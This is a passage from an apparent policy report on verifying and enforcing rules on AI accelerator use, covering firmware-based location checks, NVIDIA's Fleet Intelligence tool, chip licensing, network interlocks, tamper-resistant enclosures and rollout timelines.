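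The feature can first run in a trial setting, where it reports its decisions but never stops the chip. A trial on three months of Rubin shipments, or 216,000 GPUs, would produce the 230,000 chip-days of evidence in a little over a day. It should still last several months, because some bugs depend on rare events such as a server failure or an expired certificate. The trial would reveal little about missed violations, since anyone with a way around the feature would save it until enforcement began. Adversarial testing therefore has to continue during the trial.

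For export controls, activation is the weakest point of the plan. Smugglers won't install an update that exposes them, and a chip without a network connection never receives it. The maker could instead give each chip an initial allowance of about a year's work, after which the chip needs the reviewed firmware and a license to continue. The chip has to keep its record of the remaining allowance through a power cut, which requires antifuses or other permanent memory. If the review goes badly, the maker also needs a safe way to extend the allowance before honest customers' chips stop working.

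Foreign buyers may object to any chip with a dormant verification feature, because somebody else could turn it on later. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 accelerator, and NVIDIA denied that there were any. The maker of a chip with a dormant feature would have to disclose the feature when selling the chip, publish its design and say who can activate it.

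## Firmware and configuration changes to existing chips

A firmware update can reach the accelerators in today's data centers, but its developers can use only the circuits already on the chip, and someone has to install it on each machine.

### What an update can use

An H100 or a newer NVIDIA accelerator already has most of what a location reply or a license check needs.

| Part already on the accelerator | What an update could use it for | Limit |
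|---|---|---|
| Device key | Signing location replies, counts and reports on the installed firmware | An update can't make the key much harder to extract physically |
| Management processors | Running the new code alongside the AI work | They are small and have other jobs |
| Performance counters | Estimating how much work the chip has done | They have little protection against tampering |
| Secure boot | Keeping out firmware that the owner has altered | A voltage attack may get past it |
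| Rollback protection | Stopping the owner from going back to firmware without the feature | It helps only after the owner installs the update and the chip raises the minimum version it accepts |

The security modules on NVIDIA's and AMD's existing chips could probably handle location replies after a firmware update, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. Other components on an accelerator have their own firmware, and Petrie and Aarne point out that different companies make and sign it. The maker of a network card could therefore add some monitoring without the GPU designer's help.

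Rollback protection is probably the least certain item in the table. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100 appears to have this protection but expresses doubt that it is secure enough. If it isn't, a treaty might require new chips.

An update can't add a tamper sensor or a battery-powered clock. It also can't add wires, so any counter it adds can only count signals that already reach a processor. A chip made without a key could generate one after an update, but a verifier would have trouble telling that key from one generated by a program that imitates a chip.

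The owner can also decline the update, since a data-center GPU can run for years on old firmware behind a firewall. The manufacturer can pressure known customers by making the update a condition of warranty, technical support or future purchases. It could also make new drivers incompatible with old firmware, so that an owner who declined would gradually lose access to new software. These measures have little effect on smugglers, who have no warranty and can use old drivers for a long time. Governments can get the update onto new chips more reliably, because the factory can install it and raise the minimum firmware version before the chips ship.

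### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification is the feature for which firmware is best suited. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, as in ordinary attestation. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so

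maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the landmark (200,000 kilometers per second × 0.01 seconds ÷ 2). The signature prevents a computer closer to the landmark from answering in the chip's place.

Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur has bought H100s. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 kilometers away, and the mainland is farther. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a signed reply from one of the chips within 18 milliseconds, that chip is at most 1,800 kilometers away, so it can't be in Hainan or mainland China. A chip in the city should reply much faster.

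IAPS works through a harder case, using measured delays between data centers and a landmark in Osaka. Signals from a chip in Tokyo take 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 kilometers of Osaka and rules out China. Signals from a chip in Shanghai take 24.24 milliseconds, so that chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometers, an area that includes both Shanghai and Tokyo. The agency can't conclude that the second chip is in China, only that its owner hasn't shown that it is somewhere else.

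A slow reply alone can't show that a chip is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence, because a dishonest owner can add delay but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. An agency therefore has to set a time limit for each permitted location and investigate chips that repeatedly miss it.

### Network delay and landmarks

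Ordinary internet traffic often misses such limits because data seldom travels in a straight line and every router on the way adds a little time. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that covered 11,050 kilometers, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometers apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, which gives a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometers. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so that measurement can't rule out any location.

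Placing landmarks close to the chips solves much of this problem. A second proposal, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and describes how to run such a network. The landmarks first measure the delays among themselves to establish how fast data normally travels in each region. Each landmark then contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, because congestion can only slow a reply. The proposal cites research that located machines to within about 100 kilometers in Europe using 80 landmarks, and with similar precision in the United States using 450.

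This finer precision depends on the owner using the ordinary internet. An owner could send replies to the landmarks faster by renting dark fiber, an unused strand in an existing cable. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometers away, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which somebody with thousands of smuggled GPUs could afford.

Signals in dark fiber can't travel faster than 200,000 kilometers per second, although a radio or laser link might be faster. An agency could rule those out too by using the speed of light in a vacuum in its calculation, but IAPS found that perhaps more than half of honest results would then be inconclusive. In the Tokyo example, the maximum distance would grow from 933 to 1,400 kilometers, just enough to include Shanghai.

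The landmarks also need protection. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometers. Landmarks inside China would make the estimates more precise but be easier for the Chinese government to take over.

The server's CPU is another weakness. Most accelerators can't run the whole procedure themselves, so the CPU exchanges messages with the landmarks on the GPU's behalf. This is safe as long as the CPU only passes on replies that the GPU has signed. If the CPU had its own copy of the signing key, the owner could leave the CPU in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China undetected.

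Each millisecond spent signing also adds 100 kilometers to the maximum distance. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by having the GPU and the landmark agree on a temporary key before the timing starts. The GPU can then use a much faster calculation to authenticate each timed reply.

All of this assumes that the device key stays secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that somebody with physical access might extract the key, and propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combines a similar fingerprint with timed replies. This method placed an NVIDIA B200 within 79 kilometers of a landmark, and an older V100, whose nearest landmark was farther away, within 298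 kilometers.

### Six months, one year or four years

Researchers have tried delay-based location verification on H100s. According to Transformer, the demonstration used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a government might not need to build its own. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a newer IAPS report, calls the prototype rudimentary. A full system would still need new or updated software on the chips to communicate with the landmarks.

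Transformer also reports an IAPS estimate that such a system could take as little as six months to implement, but doesn't give the assumptions behind that figure. IAPS's 2024 paper estimates that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million, but doesn't estimate how long implementation would take.

According to the paper, the job could be small because existing security modules should be able to hold the keys and a firmware update should be able to provide the new function. The landmarks can do all the timekeeping, so the chip doesn't need an accurate clock. A few dozen ordinary servers would cover the world, since most countries are far from China and Russia and need little precision. However, the paper does not settle the details of the cryptography or who would run the system.

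Later estimates of the number of servers are higher. Transformer reports that IAPS estimated 100 to 500, at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is still tiny for a company of NVIDIA's size, so cost is unlikely to delay the project.

NVIDIA could plausibly write and test the code in six months if it wanted to, since it has the source code, the signing keys and plenty of chips to test on. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think it would be much work (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). An independent security review could add three to six months, bringing the total to about a year, which is the limit Avellar (2026) sets for a near-term method in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

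*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years for location tracking by timed messages. Its estimate may be longer because it is about treaties, which have to work against governments that have prepared to cheat. An export agency can start with the customers who cooperate and still catch careless smugglers.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA has since released its own location tool. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported in December that the company had built the technology and had been demonstrating it privately for some months. The tool would be an optional software update and would use the GPUs' confidential computing functions, which protect data while the chip is working on it and let the chip attest to its state.

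The location function is part of a service that monitors the usage, configuration and errors of a customer's GPUs. The software sends this data to NVIDIA, which estimates each GPU's location from the communication delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares the accuracy to that of locating a device by its internet address. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that NVIDIA would support Blackwell first and was considering the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Ampere came out before NVIDIA added confidential computing to its GPUs, so evidence from Ampere chips would probably be weaker.

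Customers could at first choose not to use the tool. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia then reportedly had to join the monitoring program to qualify as official NVIDIA partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The requirement for specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, known as "neoclouds", followed on November 30, 2026. The tool is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the tool will verify the identity and location of NVIDIA's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

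NVIDIA's location verification tool went from a reported private demonstration to an announced requirement in about a year. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement takes effect, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. NVIDIA ships that many in about six weeks at the recent shipping rate for Vera Rubin.

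Voltgrid News also cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is more than enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. It is much less clear whether the tool can withstand a dishonest operator, which depends on what the GPU signs.

If the GPU authenticates every timed reply, an operator who has moved it to China can't make it appear to be in Malaysia without compromising the GPU, for example by extracting its key. If the host software answers the timed messages and the GPU proves its identity separately, the operator could leave a computer in Malaysia that answers quickly and fetches the GPU's signature from China.

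A simpler way to cheat is not to install the software. To notice this, NVIDIA must compare the replies with its records of which GPUs it sold to each company. The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so the Malaysian shell company in CNAS's smuggling case would have had to use the tool only if NVIDIA had classed it as one. After the chips left, the only warning would have been a lack of replies from them. Still, a neocloud that wants to buy more GPUs has a good reason to keep its existing ones reporting, and missing replies from thousands of GPUs would give an investigator a lead.

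### A license delivered by firmware

Location verification leaves a smuggled chip fully usable. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes firmware that would make such a chip stop working after a while. Nobody has deployed this design.

Each license is a small file, signed by the regulator, that contains the ID of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. When the chip starts, its firmware checks the signature and the ID, and confirms that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It then permanently records the new serial number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down with every clock cycle. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another license.

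Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second. Counting cycles measures computing work only crudely, because the count rises even when the arithmetic units are mostly idle. But every accelerator can count cycles, and the count is used only to switch chips on or off.

The permanent record is the hardest part to add to an existing chip. Petrie suggests using spare write-once fuses but guesses that only tens or hundreds may be free. If 100 were available and each license used one, each license would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. The chip also loses the rest of its current license whenever it powers off, so a machine that restarted every week would run out of fuses in less than two years. Alternatively, the chip could request a new authorization each time it starts. This would require no fuses, but the chip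 couldn't work until the regulator replied.

Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six months for a more robust version, but acknowledges that the details of the chips' architecture aren't public. In the best case, the firmware could be in use within a year. New chips with stronger hardware protection could follow in two to four years and accept the same license files, so the regulator would not have to build its system twice.

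Petrie suggests getting owners to install the update by requiring it by law or by making it a condition of easier export approval for future purchases. Chipmakers might cooperate if licensing allowed them to sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. Petrie and Aarne say licensing could also be used in domestic regulation or a treaty, with an owner receiving the next license only after auditors had seen evidence that the previous work complied with the rules.

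The design has weaknesses that more programming can't fix. Petrie acknowledges that attackers could tamper with the meter or the circuit that halts the chip, though this might be difficult to do to thousands of chips. If a signed firmware release had a flaw, owners could exploit it on any chips they had not yet updated to a later release. Owners could also stockpile licenses in case the regulator stopped issuing them, unless they had to show that they had used their old licenses before getting new ones.

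NVIDIA opposes such features, saying in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). A license that the maker discloses to every customer is hardly a secret backdoor, but hackers could still exploit it. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licenses, and anyone who blocked the licensing service could eventually stop the chips. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, which would make theft harder but give attackers more targets to disrupt.

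### Spectre, export variants and the mining limiter

Chipmakers have changed existing chips at short notice. In June 2017, researchers told Intel and other companies about flaws in the way processors predict which instructions will come next. The flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, let one program read another's secrets, and they became public on January 3, 2018. Changes to operating systems dealt with Meltdown, but one form of Spectre also needed new microcode, a type of firmware that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Intel's microcode gave operating systems new controls over the prediction circuits, showing that an update can add functions to chips customers already own.

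The first version made some computers restart unexpectedly, and on January 22 Intel asked manufacturers and cloud companies to stop installing it. By mid-March Intel had released microcode for all the processors it had launched in the previous five years, and in April it dropped plans to update some older ones. Processors with partial fixes in hardware went on sale in the second half of 2018, and Intel launched a server generation with such fixes in April 2019. The firmware thus took about nine months from the researchers' report, including the failed first attempt, while the new server hardware took 22 months. Intel's customers also wanted the update, an advantage that a verification feature would lack.

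NVIDIA's models for China are an example of a configuration change at the factory. In late August 2022, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell its A100 accelerator in China. By early November, NVIDIA was offering the A800, which was largely the same chip with its connections to other GPUs cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA said customers could not program it to exceed the limit. After new rules in October 2023 blocked the A800 as well, NVIDIA prepared the H20, which appears to be a Hopper chip with many of its computing units switched off. Distributors were taking orders for it by early February 2024.

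These variants took roughly two to four months because NVIDIA only had to restrict circuits it had already designed and tested. A chipmaker could activate a dormant verification feature in new chips about as quickly. But the method can't add a function that the die lacks, and it didn't change the unrestricted A100s that customers already had.

NVIDIA's mining limiter is the most discouraging of these cases. In February 2021, NVIDIA released the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. NVIDIA said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. On March 15, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, the company confirmed that one of its test drivers had accidentally disabled the limiter in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people had already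 copied it.

Rollback protection would not have helped, because the faulty driver was a new release with a valid signature. NVIDIA had to introduce revised cards that didn't work with that driver, and by May 2022 mining programs could bypass the limiter completely. Petrie expects licensing to be simpler because the firmware would not have to recognize one type of work among many. Licensing would still depend on the manufacturer never signing a release that switches the check off.

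## External modules and tamper-resistant enclosures for installed chips

Unlike a firmware update, a retrofit can give inspectors a separate processor. This small computer, which Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor, monitors an accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. It can be much simpler than a GPU, so its makers could publish the whole design. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about as much computing power as one of the 192 processing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. It could recompute a random sample of roughly half a percent of the GPU's results and compare the answers.

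Where technicians attach the processor determines which data it can check. A secure enclosure is a physical barrier meant to keep the owner from altering or removing the hardware inside.

### Four places to attach a module

| Attachment point | What the module can measure | Can it block work? | Main weakness | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare PCIe slot | Samples of the accelerator's memory | Not by itself | The owner may be able to alter the data before it reaches the slot | The server's owner, and the chip designer if confidential computing is on |
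| Replaced network card | Data passing between servers | Yes | Other connections bypass the card | The data-center operator and probably the card's maker |
| Replaced server-management module | Power use and the server's condition | Possibly, by switching the server off | AI data doesn't pass through it | The operator and the server maker |
| Power meter | Electricity use over time | No | A forbidden job can imitate a permitted one | The operator |

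PCIe is the standard connection for add-in cards. A tray in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack has eight PCIe slots for storage drives, and some may be empty. NVIDIA lets other companies' cards read a GPU's memory directly, so a guarantee processor could take snapshots of a model during training. But the data passes through several components, and a skilled owner might make one of them return false data. NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked such reads as of April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, so NVIDIA would have to change it.

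The server-management module, which monitors the machine's health, is probably the easiest part to replace because operators can swap it without replacing the motherboard. But an owner could more easily feed it false readings because it sits outside the main flow of data.

A power meter needs the least access. Different kinds of AI work draw power in different patterns, and an owner can't easily falsify the measurement without physical changes. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator. An owner who knew how the meter classified jobs could adjust a forbidden job until its power use matched that of a permitted one, so the meter works better as a check on other evidence than on its own.

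### The network card as an interlock

An interlock is a module that an accelerator's data must pass through, so it can both record and block the data. Network cards are already in this position for traffic between servers. The latest ones in Petrie and Aarne's survey handle 100 gigabytes a second and contain their own processors and encryption circuits. Amazon replaces NVIDIA's cards with its own in its 72-GPU racks, which shows the swap is possible, at least for a company that designs both the card and the network.

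The interlocks would control a cluster by encrypting the data its accelerators exchange. Before a job starts, the owner lists the accelerators that will exchange data. Each interlock looks up the public keys of the approved accelerators, creates a temporary key and sends it to them in encrypted form. Any other accelerator receives only unreadable data. A treaty could use this to limit a training run to a fixed number of chips.

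The interlocks could also add up computing work without counting any of it twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two had performed only 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's solution, each interlock keeps a separate count for every contributing accelerator and retains the highest count it has received for each. The list for a million accelerators would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data they normally exchange.

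An interlock on the network card doesn't cover data that GPUs in the same rack exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. On an H100, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 for the PCIe connection that leads to the wider network. A job that fits in one rack could therefore run almost entirely outside the interlock's control. Installers would also have to cover the racks' separate network for storage and the internet.

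Moving the interlock closer to the chip would reduce the blind spot but require much faster hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's PCIe traffic takes computing power equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's own, compared with 3 percent for NVLink and 11 percent for the memory connection.

Wang et al. (2025) built a prototype, ccAI, that processes the PCIe packets going to and from an accelerator. They designed it to keep AI work confidential, so it shows that equipment on this path can handle the traffic, but not that it can distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

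### Verification hardware in the network

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes narrow-purpose devices that verify network traffic. These devices compute digital fingerprints of all the data that passes and send only the fingerprints to the inspectors, while the owner stores the data. Later, the inspectors choose some of the fingerprints, and the owner sends the matching data to a neutral data center that the treaty partners build and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprints, check whether the work followed the rules and report only the answer.

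Such devices don't need a leading-edge manufacturing process, so rival states could make them together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think hardware outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. They say many questions about the complete scheme's difficulty, cost and timing are still unanswered, and they expect rules on data-center computing to become verifiable after a few years of serious work.

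*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes one such device in detail, a gateway between a data center and the outside world. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fiber, give the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors. The owner can then confirm that the inspectors receive only fingerprints, without having to trust the inspectors' equipment.

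The gateway also removes places where the owner could hide messages in outgoing traffic. It sends packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites parts of their headers with random numbers. The gateway produces each number by combining a value from the owner with a value from the inspectors. Both sides commit to their values before either reveals one, so neither can choose the result.

Inspectors can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If the owner misreports 0.1 percent of them, checking 3,200 gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

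Cankaya and colleagues have tested the idea only in software. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans packets at the higher speed, so engineers can probably close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

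A harder problem is that an AI model's answers can carry hidden data. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case calculation, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable calculations would reduce the leak, because inspectors could rerun a job and expect identical answers. The gateway also does little about a secret job whose results stay inside the building.

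Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), estimates that devices at the edge would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the data center they monitor, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion data center. Devices on the internal network would reveal more about the work, but Cankaya expects that they would have to be introduced in several phases. One reason, according to Baker and colleagues, is that a device recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples. Another is that confidential computing would make the data unreadable unless the owner disclosed some keys or turned the function off.

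In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, places such devices in a larger system. That system repeats selected calculations on several different kinds of computer and wipes the accelerators' memory. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the design still needs criticism on paper before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

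### Seals, meshes and self-destruction

The simplest enclosure is tamper-evident, meaning it shows inspectors whether somebody has opened it. A locked rack with numbered seals and a camera would qualify. Data centers already have fences and cameras, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates joint monitoring of their entrances as feasible in less than two years. It suggests that inspectors install their own cameras facing the chips.

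Petrie and Aarne note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seal designs, but doing this to many racks without being caught would be difficult. If an owner had opened 28 of 1,389 racks, inspectors who checked 100 at random would have about an 88 percent chance of checking at least one that had been opened, though they would still have to recognize the damage.

A tamper-responsive enclosure automatically erases keys or disables the accelerator when it detects an intrusion. It can detect one with radio or by having its walls lined with the kind of wire mesh that also works in a chip package. The radio system in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) sends a signal through the inside of an enclosure, records how it arrives at a receiver and raises an alarm if the pattern changes too much. Petrie and Aarne caution that the system was tested only with metal probes.

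Designers can also derive the secret key from the enclosure, as they can from a mesh in a chip package. If the key only signs reports, a damaged device can no longer produce valid ones. Making the damage stop the accelerator as well is harder. The key could unlock firmware that the chip needs, but an attacker who obtained one unlocked copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

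For a retrofit, the response to tampering could instead be physical. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that send a destructive surge into the accelerator. Speakers at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, reported tests in which a self-destruct device destroyed the GPU it was mounted next to. The tests showed that the response can work on real hardware, but a data-center operator would worry more about the device going off by accident. Petrie and colleagues want the tamper detector to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

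The best existing benchmark is level 4, the highest level of the FIPS 140 standard. It requires a device to detect penetration from any direction and erase its keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with this rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, but thought a government could probably defeat even the best enclosures. In 2001, researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM device, the 4758, without opening it, by exploiting a flaw in its software. The code inside a good enclosure therefore still needs careful review.

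Existing tamper-resistant enclosures protect small cryptographic processors that typically use a few tens of watts, far less than the 1,200 watts a B200 uses. O'Gara and colleagues identify heat as a central problem in adapting these enclosures to AI chips, because any path that lets heat out can weaken the barrier.

### Enclosing a chip, a server or a rack

A larger enclosure is usually quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip, but it contains more parts that can fail. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, based on Meta's Llama 3 training run. The table applies that rate to enclosures of different sizes.

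| Enclosure | Accelerators inside | Heat from accelerators | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 1.2 kilowatts | 5.7 years |
| One tray | 4 | 4.8 kilowatts | 17 months |
| One rack | 72 | 86 kilowatts | 29 days |
| Eight racks | 576 | 691 kilowatts | 3.6 days |

The real intervals between repairs would be longer, because Meta confirmed a hardware cause for only 78 percent of these interruptions and a restart fixes some faults. Technicians would still have to open each sealed rack every month or two. A data center with 100,000 accelerators would have about 48 failures a day, far too many for an international inspector to attend each repair in person.

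Enclosing each tray might be the best compromise. Technicians could replace a faulty tray with a sealed spare and send the old one to a supervised workshop, so inspectors would only have to watch the workshop. The operator could also leave failed accelerators in a sealed rack and install extra ones to compensate. But at the failure rate in the table, a rack would lose about 13 of its 72 accelerators in a year if every failure were permanent. Petrie and Aarne add that spares are harder to use in Google's TPU systems, where chips pass data to their neighbors in a grid, so one failed chip disrupts the routes.

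Larger enclosures also make cooling easier. If the barrier surrounds a whole tray or rack instead of fitting between a chip and its cooling plate, the plate can stay inside and liquid can flow through pipes in the wall. Designers could avoid exposing the internal pipes by using a closed loop and a heat exchanger at the boundary. Air cooling needs openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal-coated foam to block any straight path for a tool.

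A false alarm on a tamper-evident enclosure requires an inspection, but on a tamper-responsive one it can destroy the contents. If one enclosure in 1,000 destroys its contents this way each year, a site with 100,000 accelerators loses about 100 of them a year. That average is the same whether each enclosure holds one accelerator or a rack of 72, but with racks the site loses 72 at a time. Frequent repairs would probably also make false alarms more common in a large enclosure.

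MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes an even larger boundary, a sheet-metal enclosure with doors around eight racks. Radio jammers, sensors and surprise inspections would keep the owner from secretly sending much data by routes other than the monitored cables. The study estimates that the parts would cost less than 1 percent of the cluster's price, but it bases this on three weeks of research and no test installation. The enclosure does not stop an owner from misusing the accelerators inside it, so it is useful only if the cables are also monitored.

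### The development roadmap

Petrie and Aarne outline a $10 million to $100 million project to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, an interlock based on a network card, and software to check the work. They expect the enclosure to be usable within one to three years.

| Part of the project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study of existing network cards | 2–4 |
| Design of a new guarantee processor | 10–40 |
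| Recording and checking the accelerators' operations | About 24 |
| Deciding whether the recorded work follows basic rules | 4 |
| More sophisticated rules | 10 or more |

The total ranges from about 42 person-years without the more sophisticated rules to about 92 with them. At $300,000 per person-year, salaries would cost $13 million to $28 million. Most budgets in the range would leave money for test chips and attempts to break the system. A team of 30 would need about 1.4 to 3.1 years if its members could divide the work perfectly.

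These estimates date from April 2025. AI agents can now lay out simple processors without human help, so designing the guarantee processor may take less labor than Petrie and Aarne expected. Manufacturing it still takes time, and OpenTitan's standalone security chip started production 15 months after tapeout. Reprogrammable chips would avoid that wait, and Petrie and Aarne think auditors might find them easier to inspect, but these chips are slower and use more power for the same work.

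Petrie and Aarne expect deployment to take two to four years if the modules are easy to integrate, so a project that started in January 2027 would finish between January 2029 and January 2031. Harack and colleagues' estimate of "several months" is for simpler hardware, without a new guarantee processor beside every accelerator or software that interprets the work as it happens.

Several problems could make integration harder. Large cloud companies have their own network cards, encryption and cluster setup methods, which would be expensive to replace. Network speeds also keep rising. Petrie and Aarne want a design that handles 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second, so a module that took four years to develop could be too slow for the newest machines. The guarantee processor also has to read memory at the right moment, because an accelerator may overwrite a result before the processor has checked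 it. Petrie and Aarne recommend studying this timing early, along with how often data centers need to open their machines. If a government required a security certificate, getting it would take additional time.

If the full design proves too difficult, the same processor, in the same enclosure, could run a simpler check that recognizes suspicious patterns. This check would be less reliable, but it could still be installed. If even the simpler check required changes inside the accelerator, inspectors would have to wait for the chip designers to build the feature into a new product.

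### Installing modules on 100,000 accelerators

A company with 100,000 accelerators in 72-chip racks would have 1,389 racks. Each rack has 18 trays, and in the system that Petrie and Aarne describe, each tray has four network cards. Replacing all the cards would take about 100,000 new ones.

Assume that a crew needs an hour to shut down a rack, 45 minutes to remove, change and return each tray, two and a half hours to restart and test the rack, and three hours to apply seals and record them. That is 20 hours per rack. If each crew works 40 hours a week,

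weeks = racks × hours per rack ÷ (crews × 40)

With 20 crews, the work would take about 35 weeks (1,389 × 20 ÷ 800). The table compares this with two simpler jobs, whose hours are also assumed.

| Work on each rack | Hours per rack | Weeks with 20 crews | Weeks with 50 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals on the outside | 2 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| One new management module per tray | 8 | 14 | 5.6 |
| Four new network cards per tray, plus seals | 20 | 35 | 14 |

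Twenty crews would take about 20 racks out of service at a time, or 1.4 percent of the total. The operator could probably tolerate that, but accelerators with encrypting interlocks can't exchange readable data with those without them. The operator would have to divide its cluster during the work or leave the encryption off until crews had finished the last rack. Failed tests, missing parts and travel between sites would add time.

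The same crews couldn't keep up with new machines. NVIDIA ships about 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or 230 a week. At two racks per crew per week, fitting network cards to all of them after delivery would occupy 115 crews permanently. Having server makers install the modules during assembly, with inspectors at the factory, would be much more practical. Crews would then go only to the data centers that already have their machines.

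## How long until most computing capacity carries the feature

AI chips sold before a verification feature becomes available keep working without it, so the feature's share of installed computing capacity rises only as data centers add new chips and retire old ones.

### A simple model

Suppose installed capacity doubles every D months, every new chip has the feature from month 0, and owners never retire a chip. If the capacity at month 0 is S, it grows to S × 2^(t/D) after t months. The old chips still provide S, which is a fraction 2^(−t/D) of the new total, so

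fleet share = 1 − 2^(−t/D)

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019, doubling every 10 months. At that rate (D = 10), the fleet share is 56 percent after 12 months, 81 percent after 24 and 90 percent after 33.

The newest estimate of the doubling time is nine months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That rate is for sales, but if sales keep growing steadily, the installed total eventually grows at almost the same rate. For example, if annual sales are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units, the total grows 3.5-fold in the second year, 2.8-fold in the third and 2.6-fold in the fourth.

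| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 33 months | Time to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 60% | 84% | 92% | 30 months |
| 10 months | 56% | 81% | 90% | 33 months |
| 18 months | 37% | 60% | 72% | 60 months |
| 24 months | 29% | 50% | 61% | 80 months |

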